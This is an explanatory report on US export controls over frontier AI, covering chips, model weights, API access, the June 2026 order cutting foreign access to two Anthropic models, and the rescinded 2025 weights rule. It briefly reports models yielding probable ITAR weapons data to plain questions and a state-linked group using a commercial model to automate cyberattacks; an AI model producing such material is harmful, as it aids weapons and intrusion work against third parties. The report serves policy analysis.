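# Export controls on access to frontier AI models and their weights: how they work, how they are enforced and what they cost

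## What are governments trying to control: chips, model weights or the running model?

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to civilian products with military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has also used them to keep advanced artificial intelligence from China and some other countries. It first restricted the chips that AI runs on. It later tried to restrict the transfer of finished AI models and, in June 2026, the use of two models over the internet.

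These rules aim to control access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the American companies that build them. A government that wants to keep such a model from a rival can restrict the chips used to train and run it, the file that contains its weights, or remote access to the running model. Much of the dispute over the rules arises because these measures work so differently.

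### From a request to an answer

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a set of rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls on civilian goods, describes how developers make one. They first design the arrangement of the operations, called the architecture, and write it in code. The model's output is mostly meaningless at this stage. They then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the model weights, the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. Architectures are often public, and where they are not, a competitor may find it much easier to work one out than to train new weights. Most of what a developer has paid for is therefore in the weights, which are in practice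 a large computer file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. Most customers of a frontier developer never hold the weights. They use an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's servers.

Suppose a translation company in Toronto uses an American model to translate contracts. Its program sends the text of a contract to the API, with a key that identifies the company's account. A server checks the key and passes the text to a machine in a data center, say in Virginia. The chips in that machine already have the weights in memory. They turn the text into numbers, run those numbers through the weights and produce the translation a word or part of a word at a time. The translation then goes back to Toronto, while the chips and the weights stay in the data center.

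Customers often reach a developer's model through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power or access to models on its machines. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers such access through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a page of Bedrock's documentation, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon owns and operates, one for each developer in each region. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see customers' requests or the model's answers. For certain models, however, customers must accept a setting, described in AWS's *Data retention*, under which Amazon may keep the data and share it with the developer. Under another setting, Amazon stores nothing.

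Anyone who writes a rule has to allow for the customer, the machine and the developer being in three different countries, and for the developer knowing less about the customer than the cloud provider does. If the data center is abroad, the weights have also crossed a border, even though no customer receives them. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

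### What each kind of access gives away

| What the seller provides | What the recipient gains | Can the seller withdraw it? | What the seller can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, sold | Power to train or run any model | No | Very little after the sale |
| Chips, rented | The same power while the rental lasts | Yes, at any moment | Amount of use; identity, if the provider checks it |
| Weights | A private copy of one finished model | No | Nothing, once the copy is on the recipient's machines |
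| Answers through an API | The output of one model | Yes, for future requests | Account and amount of use; often the requests too |

Chips are the most general of these goods, because a buyer can use them to train its own models. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment that two policy researchers sent to the US government, compares selling chips with renting them. It points out that a seller controls only the first destination and the first buyer. After that, the seller can't control resale or use, and the government can only punish violations it detects. A cloud provider keeps the chips and sells time on them, so it can stop the service at any stage. It also already measures each customer's use for billing, and a very large bill can indicate that someone is training a frontier model.

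*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Nvidia, the chip designer, had developed software that can show which country certain chips are running in. This makes part of that comparison out of date, because Heim and Egan wrote that nobody could monitor a chip after export. The software appears to work only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, and Nvidia says it cannot use the software to turn a chip off. A seller may now learn that a chip has been diverted, but it still cannot recover the chip.

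A company that rents out computing power can cut off a customer, but this is useful only if it knows who the customer is. Tang and Tran cite reports that users with links to China rented computing power through intermediaries that hid the users' identities. They call remote rental "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

Weights are hard to control mainly because copying them costs almost nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that once thieves have taken a set of weights, they can copy it and send it anywhere in the world at once. A lawful recipient who breaks a promise can do the same. Anyone who has the file can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer seeing any of the requests, and nobody can recall the copy.

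A copy of the weights is useless without chips to run it, so a chip shortage still limits how many people it can serve. The copy also does not improve when the developer releases a successor. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Governments cannot withhold these open-weight models, and the 2025 framework did not require a license for them.

A seller can quickly cut off customers who receive a model's answers but not its weights. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut foreigners out of two models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. A similar order could not have cut off foreigners who already had the weights.

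Access through an API is not fully reversible. Closing an account stops future answers, but the customer keeps the earlier ones. A program for breaking into a network still works after its author loses access to the model that helped write it. A customer who has collected enough answers can also use them to train another model, a practice called distillation, and so keep some of the original model's ability after the account is closed.

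### How an export control works

In the United States, most of this work falls to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations cover some less sensitive military items, products with both civilian and military uses, and purely commercial goods. They apply to gifts as well as sales. According to a BIS guide (2020), whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The exporter has to work this out before sending anything.

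An exporter starts by classifying the item. BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The exporter uses the code to look up the reasons for the control and the countries it applies to. Anything that falls under the EAR but is not on the list goes into a residual category called EAR99, and usually needs no license unless the destination, the recipient or the use is restricted.

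The entry for advanced AI chips, ECCN 3A090, relies on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. In the January 2025 text, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more fell into the stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, whatever its size. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 could also fall into it if it packed enough performance into a small area. A neighboring entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips.

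The controls also depend on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups. The group that matters most for AI is Country Group D:5, the countries that the State Department has placed under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela in this group. China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, is also in the group, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not in D:5, but many of the AI rules name it alongside the group.

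Restrictions based only on destination country would be easy to get around, since a Chinese company could order chips through a subsidiary in an unrestricted country. In October 2023, BIS therefore began to require a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The regulations also name organizations that may receive American goods only with a license or not at all.

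An export can require a license because of its end use, even when the item, the country and the buyer would not otherwise require one. For example, the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips applies when an exporter knows that chips are going to a data center that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau.

A license is BIS's permission for the transaction. BIS may review applications with a presumption of denial, which in practice is close to a ban, or case by case on their merits, and it can attach conditions. In January 2026 it moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip somewhat below the best. Tang and Tran list some of the terms: shipments to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and the buyer must prevent unauthorized outsiders from using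 the chips remotely. They doubt that anyone can check whether such promises are kept once the chips are in China. BIS also writes license exceptions, which let exporters make transactions it considers low-risk without applying for a license.

### The reasons for control, and the years when it meant chips

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022, its argument was largely military. It expected foreign armed forces and intelligence services to use advanced AI for faster decisions, logistics, autonomous weapons and electronic warfare, and to monitor their own citizens. By January 2025, BIS could draw on a wider official assessment, in which AI also supports cyberattacks and lowers the barriers to chemical and biological weapons for people without expert training. The other declared purpose is to maintain American leadership in technology, which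 the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), treats as a matter of national security in itself.

That last aim can be a reason against a control as well as for one. The 2025 framework argues that American companies may have to build large data centers abroad to keep their lead, and a rule that is too strict would stop them from doing so.

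The purposes also call for different controls. A country that wants its own AI industry mainly needs chips. An army that wants a model on a closed network needs weights, or the chips to train its own model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only a model's answers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, repeats Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Limits on chip exports do little to prevent that kind of use, and blocking a rival's engineers from an American API does not affect the chips they use to train their own models.

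Until 2025 the United States focused almost entirely on chips and their supply chain. The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips for China and equipment for making them. BIS extended them to more countries a year later, and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need in December 2024. Using the chips remotely remained legal, and in December 2023 Heim and Egan noted that Chinese companies could rent the same chips they were not allowed to buy. They advised against a general ban on renting, partly because an immediate ban would push customers toward other suppliers and the United States could always impose one later.

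The January 2025 framework contained the first control on model weights, under a new code, ECCN 4E091. BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. BIS wrote that the framework placed "no new restrictions" on access to the running model through applications and APIs, because the agency wanted to control where the weights and large chip clusters were located while letting the rest of the world keep using the models. The June 2026 order to Anthropic departed from that approach, and HSF Kramer describe it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The November rule then dealt with rented chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the shipment limits by using data centers in third countries.

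The underlying law is older than the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* begins its definition of the term with an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Shipping chips to Shanghai fits those words, and so does sending a file of weights to a server there. It is much less clear that they fit the Toronto company's translation, which left the country while the model that produced it stayed in Virginia.

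## Is using a model over the internet an export under US law?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that a foreigner who uses ordinary software on an American server has not received an export of that software. Whether frontier models are different became urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models. The department did not publish its legal reasoning. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) draws on the regulations to identify three claims the department could have made. The control might cover only the weights, particular answers on the ground that they contain controlled information, or any foreign use of the running model.

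To test these theories, suppose an engineer at a company in Shanghai uses an API to reach an American model running in Virginia. The engineer asks for code to control a plasma etcher, a machine that carves circuits into silicon. This kind of etcher is on BIS's control list, and an American company would need a license to send the etcher's designs to China. The model writes the code and explains the settings, and the text goes to Shanghai.

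### If the weights are the controlled item

Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export control. They are a file, and sending a file abroad is an export in the most basic sense. But the Shanghai engineer sends and receives only text while the weights stay in Virginia, so a license requirement for weights doesn't cover the engineer's use of the model.

Export controls can apply to a developer's dealings with its own staff. Under the deemed export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, even though nothing leaves the country. The destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada. The rule exempts US permanent residents and certain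 protected groups, such as refugees, according to an older text of it in the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, controlled technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection "reveals" it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. That seems to cover a foreign researcher who opens the weight files to study them. A foreign colleague in sales who only types questions into the model learns no more about the weights than a customer in Toronto does. So even within the company, a control on weights would apply to some foreign employees and not others.

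The deemed-export rule may not cover weights, because it excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Weights are not a program in the usual sense, but like object code they are made to be run, and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by classifying weights as technology under ECCN 4E091, where the E stands for technology. It deleted that entry in November 2026, so a company could now argue that weights are object code and the rule excludes them.

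Rozenshtein worries that, under this theory, a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that alarmed the government, and that over time it would make it hard for American developers to hire foreign talent. Universities, national laboratories and defense companies already comply with the deemed-export rule by writing technology control plans, which typically combine staff screening, training, access restrictions and logs of who has used what. An AI developer could do the same at some cost, so the damage need not be as severe as Rozenshtein fears, at least if BIS granted licenses for the foreign researchers who need them.

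Controls on model weights don't help a government that wants to cut off users. Anthropic says the June order covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and a control on weights cannot extend that far.

### If remote use is itself the export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first dealt with remote use in January 2009, when it answered a letter asking whether cloud computing services fell under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These services let customers store data and run programs on a provider's machines. BIS (2009) replied that the services were not covered, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

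The opinion also considered who exports the results when a foreign user runs a calculation on an American server and takes the results home. BIS reasoned that the user gets the main benefit, so the provider is not normally the exporter. The user cannot be the exporter either, because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. On this reasoning, the results may cross the border without anyone being responsible for exporting them.

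A provider still exports something if it sends the customer controlled software, or manuals and advice that are not publicly available. More importantly, the EAR restrict some services even where there is no export. An American needs a license to provide any service that they know will directly assist with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable. A company that rents out servers and can't see what its customers run will seldom know this, but an AI developer that reads or automatically screens requests may well find out.

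The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a second opinion in January 2011, listed as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". It concerned foreign administrators who maintain a provider's servers and may see customers' controlled data there. BIS did not regard the provider as the exporter of that data, so it did not regard the administrators' access as a deemed export by the provider. Because that reasoning depends on the data belonging to the customer, it does not extend to the provider's own controlled items. For an AI developer, the most obvious such item is the model.

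The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) is the opinion closest to the case of a frontier model. It answered a question about online stores whose customers use an application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. The question included encryption software that was itself on the control list, and foreign government agencies that would have needed a license to receive a copy. The agency observed that the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It concluded that "there is no export of software", and therefore no basis for requiring a license.

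The Shanghai engineer likewise sends text to a program running in Virginia and gets text back. On the reasoning of BIS's 2014 opinion, this remote use is not an export of the model. That holds even if the model is on the control list, because the software in the opinion was already on it.

The Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* questions this, pointing out that a foreign user of a remote program uses it just as someone who had installed it would. If a control is meant to keep a capability from someone, it is odd for it to depend on where the program is stored. The objection is stronger for frontier models than for the photo editor in the blog's example, because few customers could run the weights themselves and most would only ever want remote access. It is a reason to change the definition of an export, but it does not show that the current definition already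 covers remote use.

The government's stronger argument would rest on the limits of the opinions themselves. BIS wrote in 2009 that different facts might produce different obligations. The customers in that case ran whatever they chose on rented machines, and the provider couldn't see what they ran, whereas an AI developer supplies the program, trains it and often sees the requests. This distinction is weaker against the 2014 opinion, because the company there also supplied the program. The opinions also gave only BIS's view. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that no other major export agency had yet issued formal guidance on cloud computing, and BIS warned the 2009 inquirer that a service might need a separate license under Treasury sanctions.

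Still, the position lasted. According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS historically saw no export when foreigners used software on an American server, provided that they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. These conditions are easy to breach by accident. The National Law Review gives the example of platforms that speed up their service by loading a small program onto the user's computer, perhaps without the user noticing. If the user is abroad, that program has left the country even if the main software stays on the server.

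The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not abandon its old position when it restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to move the chips to the overseas data center or to put them to a new use once they are there, so BIS didn't have to call the customer's remote session an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old exemption without entirely overturning it, although Morrison Foerster report that BIS also made "contestable assertions" in it about the legality of earlier remote access. The rule does not settle whether an answer sent to Shanghai from chips in Virginia is an export.

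In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not already cover it. A bill is weak evidence of what an older statute means, since legislators sometimes pass laws merely to remove doubt. The agency's own opinions are much stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

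### If the answer is the export

In 2014, just before it concluded that no software had been exported, BIS remarked that "there may be export of technology in this context". When someone in Shanghai uses a model hosted in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia, but the answer sent to Shanghai may contain technology that BIS controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR define technology as "information necessary for" developing, producing or using an item, or for related activities such as repair. The information can take any form, including written messages, plans and formulae. The definition does not depend on who or what produced it. If an American engineer emailed the etcher code and its explanation to Shanghai, that could be an export of technology. Under the outputs theory, the same text would be just as much an export if a model wrote it.

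Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this case most fully, drawing on testing by the Law Reform Institute. It gives a "clear answer" that existing law covers such outputs, because a missile schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. It would be a poor reading of the regulations to exempt a company from them because a machine wrote the forbidden email.

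The theory covers less than it may seem to, however. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces a passage of the EAR that controls technology "required" for a listed item. General programming advice would not qualify merely because it is useful to someone who builds etchers. "Use" is defined separately as six activities, from operation to refurbishing, and a list entry that names only some of them controls only information about those. So the engineer's answer might be controlled if it explained how to achieve the performance that put the etcher on the list, but might not be if it showed how to read a temperature sensor.

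Published information is also exempt. Models learn largely from public text, and Just Security accepts that many answers will only repeat it. But a model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contained, and giving an answer to one customer does not publish it. Both points seem right, and they mean that someone would have to check each answer against everything already published to know whether the exemption applied.

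The State Department administers separate rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control "technical data" about military items. According to Berkeley Lab, the definition of technical data excludes, among other things, information in the public domain and general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The ITAR exemption for public information is narrower than the EAR's because it depends on particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research, while under the EAR an open website is enough. If the Shanghai engineer had asked about a missile guidance system, an answer assembled from public web pages could be exempt under the EAR's test but not under the ITAR's.

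The Law Reform Institute tested whether models produce such material, working with a specialist who had previously analyzed ITAR classifications for the State Department. It asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to trick their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapon. The testers, not the State Department, made that judgment, and they did not build anything to check that the answers were correct. The tests suggest the problem is real, but they did not measure how often it arises or how much the answers would help anyone.

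Just Security argues that the company that built the model and gave the user access would be liable, because an exporter is whoever has the authority "to determine and control" what leaves the country. Civil liability under these rules is strict, so a developer could be liable even if the user had tricked the model. But in its 2009 cloud opinion, BIS declined to treat the provider as the exporter of what a customer produced on its machines. The two positions can perhaps be reconciled, because a company that rents out a bare server contributes nothing to the content of the result, whereas a model developer's product generates it. BIS has not drawn that distinction, so developers can't be sure whether they would be treated as exporters.

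A developer would also find it hard to comply. Sending the same information might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Customers can lie about their nationality and location, and a specialist may need hours to classify one document. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a business could itself make a deemed export if its foreign employees used a restricted model through an internal tool, even if the tool sent the requests automatically.

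The outputs theory is therefore the best legal basis for restricting some answers, but a poor one for switching off a model. The Toronto company's translated contracts, for example, contain no controlled technology on any reading. Rozenshtein explains that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to argue that the ban was a precaution, needed because the guardrails fail too often to block only the dangerous answers. Anthropic disputed that claim about the guardrails.

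### How one letter can impose a control

BIS normally changes the EAR by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can send a company an is-informed letter, telling it that certain transactions now require a license. Several sections of part 744 of the EAR provide for this, generally where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a prohibited use or user. The requirement takes effect immediately and binds only the company that receives the letter. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on this power in June 2026, and notes that BIS had earlier used it to block sales of advanced chips to China.

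Other agencies can't usually work this way. The Administrative Procedure Act makes most of them publish a proposed rule and take comments, and it lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted export controls from both provisions. The export control statute, as published on GovInfo, provides that functions under it "shall not be subject to" the relevant sections, with limited exceptions. A company can still argue in court that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute, but these claims are harder to win than an ordinary claim that an agency acted unreasonably.

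A letter can require a license for an export that previously needed none, but it can't turn something into an export that doesn't meet the definition. If remote use is not an export, a letter about exports does not cover it. The government might instead rely on its power over services that assist weapons programs, which applies even without an export. But that power concerns what a customer is going to do, so it would be an awkward basis for excluding every foreigner, including Anthropic's own staff.

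Because BIS does not have to publish such a letter, outsiders may be unable to tell which theory it is using. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, complains that the government is settling the question case by case, so a general policy may take shape before anyone has debated it. He describes two standards that officials might be applying. They could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not, which would keep controls rare. Or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, which might cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer sees a case for the broader standard, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean waiting too long. He also suspects that agencies will drift toward it because it is easier to administer.

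### The free-speech objection

American courts faced a similar dispute in the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software and treated posting the source code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favor. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, and that applicants had no firm deadline for a decision and inadequate access to a court.

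The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed, because anyone could feed source code into a computer and obtain working encryption, which is not true of an essay about mathematics. It had some success with this argument in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996). Officials had let a cryptography textbook go abroad freely, including its printed code, but refused to do the same for a disk containing that code. A federal trial judge upheld the decision, reasoning that the government was not trying to suppress the ideas.

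Hoefer writes that the debates after these suits settled that governments can control intangible code. That may be true of policy, but the constitutional question remained open. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

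The objection varies in strength across the three theories. It is weakest for weights, which people run and hardly ever read, so the government's argument about function fits them even better than it fitted encryption code. It is stronger for outputs, because an explanation of how an etcher works is ordinary technical prose, and a rule that forbids it because of its subject is a rule about content. Working control code is closer to the disk in *Karn*. It is unsettled whether a model's answer counts as anyone's speech, although American users could also claim a right to receive it. A ban on all remote use avoids singling out any subject, but it blocks a vast amount of harmless text along with the small amount that is dangerous.

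An is-informed letter has much the same faults that the *Bernstein* judges found in the encryption rules: no published standard, wide official discretion and little access to the courts. A company challenging such a letter could use the judges' reasoning, but the court withdrew the opinion, so no judge would have to follow it.

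## How were model weights put under export control, and why was the control dropped?

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added the weights of the most powerful AI models to its control list. The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also limited worldwide sales of advanced chips.

BIS had two reasons for controlling weights besides the ease of copying them. First, developers build safeguards into their models to stop them from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily than someone who uses the model through a chatbot or an API. Second, a rival without the weights needs thousands of advanced chips for months to train its own model, and BIS was already restricting those chips.

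### Which models the control covered

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any model whose training took 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations, unless the developer had published them. "Parameters" meant every value that a model learns in training, so the entry covered weights but not architecture or code. The count of operations included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting the data.

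BIS chose this measure because a model's performance generally rises with the computing power used to train it, and developers set a computing budget before they start. BIS did not control smaller models, because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the threshold at roughly double the computing power used to train the most advanced models of the time. The control therefore covered no existing model when it appeared. BIS was aiming at the next generation, and noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models severalfold each year.

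The entry has a technical note on how to count training operations. To process one piece of training data, a simple model performs two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four per parameter. A model with N parameters trained on D pieces of data therefore needs about 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words.

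Take two invented models whose developers keep the weights private. Model A has 1 trillion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is above the threshold, so 4E091 covers its weights. Model B has 400 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a third of the threshold, and 4E091 does not apply.

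The result for Model B can change if Model A wrote some of its training text. When more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights were private, the developer had to add that model's training too. Suppose Model A wrote 2 trillion of Model B's 15 trillion tokens, or about 13%. Writing them took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, at two per parameter per token. The total for Model B becomes 3.6 × 10²⁵ + 0.4 × 10²⁵ + 12 × 10²⁵ = 1.6 × 10²⁶, so its weights are controlled. Without this provision, a developer could have kept a large model at home and freely exported a smaller one that had learned from it.

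### How open-weight models moved the threshold

BIS exempted published weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could study the safety of open models, and small companies had built some of the best translation software on them.

The rule also exempted private models that were no better than the best public one, since there was little reason to steal or divert them. The threshold was the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced open-weight model on a set of common benchmarks. Any private model trained with fewer operations was exempt. If someone released an open-weight model that would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match, Model A, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, would become exempt without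 any amendment to the rule. It didn't matter who released the model, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing one better than the existing open-weight models.

Under another provision, companies that trained an open-weight model further and kept the result private could add at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. In the example, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of 2 × 10²⁶.

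Developers could classify their own models by capability, using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a ruling. The number of training operations was easier to check than a benchmark comparison, but it was a cruder measure of danger. BIS noted that private advances in method had let some developers get more capability from the same computing power. A developer with a good enough method could therefore have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to build a model more dangerous than Model A, and this entry would not have required a license to export it.

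### Who could receive the weights

Exporting controlled weights to any destination, including allies, required a license. An exception removed most of the burden for companies based in 19 places: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway and ten members of the European Union. BIS looked at where the company had its headquarters, where its ultimate parent was located and where the company would keep the weights.

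| Recipient abroad | Requirement under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Company based in one of the 19 places, storing the weights outside Macau and Country Group D:5 | No license, if the facility met the security conditions |
| The same company, storing them in Macau or a D:5 country | License |
| Company based anywhere else | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Customer using an API, with no copy of the weights | No license |

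So an American cloud provider could run Model A in its own data center in Brazil for Brazilian customers, if the data center was secure enough. A Brazilian bank that wanted a private copy on its own machines would probably have been refused. But the developer could have published Model A for anyone in the world, including in China, without asking permission. BIS defended this exemption by citing the benefits of openness, and a published model is indeed useful to far more people than a private copy. But publication is also the most complete form of proliferation, and the exemption let developers decide whether to do it.

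The rule also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. If a French company trained a model above the threshold in France on chips subject to American export rules, the same licensing rules applied to its weights. The company could have sold copies to Japanese firms under the exception, but would have needed an American license to sell one to an Indian firm.

The control restricted foreign staff less than Rozenshtein's later concerns about a weights control might suggest. The deemed-export requirement for 4E091 did not apply to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the 19 places, so an American developer could let an Indian researcher on its permanent staff study the weights without a license. The exemption did not clearly cover visitors or short-term contractors.

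### Security conditions for weights stored abroad

A company that used the exception had to keep the weights in a facility that met three groups of requirements, which BIS wanted in place by January 15, 2026. The first covered the building and its systems, which had to meet a demanding US government standard for cloud security. An outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

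The second group dealt with the weights file. The weights had to be stored on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data. The operator also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to them and limit how fast data could leave. If that limit still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API secured against extraction.

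For example, a model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up one terabyte. A steady leak of about 63 kilobytes a second would carry all of it out in six months. A chatbot that sends each user 200 characters a second reaches that rate with just over 300 users at once. So nearly any popular service would have needed the stricter protection, even though its normal output contained no weights.

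The third group covered people. The operator had to vet everyone with access to the data center and run a program to detect insider threats. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. It also had to look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in any of those places.

### Training for foreign customers, and use through an API

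Instead of importing weights from a developer, a foreign company can rent computing power in the United States and train its own model. The training sends nothing abroad, but when it ends, the cloud provider hands over the weights and the customer can send them to its head office.

BIS dealt with this by adding "red flag 28" to its guidance for exporters. A red flag is a warning sign that should prompt a company to ask questions before going ahead. Red flag 28 applied when a provider helped to train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the 19 places. For example, if the American subsidiary of an Indian company rented a cluster in Virginia to train Model A, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored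 the warning risked being treated as an accomplice in an illegal export.

This was a fairly weak safeguard, since a customer that planned to break the law could answer no. The provider also needed to know roughly how large the finished model's training run would be. It could estimate that from the chips and hours it had rented out, but a customer could split the work among several providers.

The rule did not restrict API access, so the Toronto translation company and the Shanghai engineer could have kept sending requests to Model A in Virginia. Large data centers abroad that had BIS's special approval to receive chips could not train a 4E091 model for a company based outside the 19 places, but they could sell such a company API access or computing power for inference. BIS would prohibit those services abroad only if it also restricted them on machines in the United States.

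### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, quotes the department as calling the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department said it was acting to keep the United States ahead in AI.

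The announcement came amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The allies were likely angry in part because the list of favored countries left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal. Most of the protests were probably about chips, because the chip limits would have affected sales at once, whereas the weights control applied to no existing model and to a kind of sale that developers rarely made. BIS itself had judged in January that developers of the most advanced private models kept their weights closely held.

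The measures Commerce announced with the change concerned Huawei's chips, the training of Chinese models on American chips, and the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers. Nextgov pointed out that they did not address the old rule's provisions on weights.

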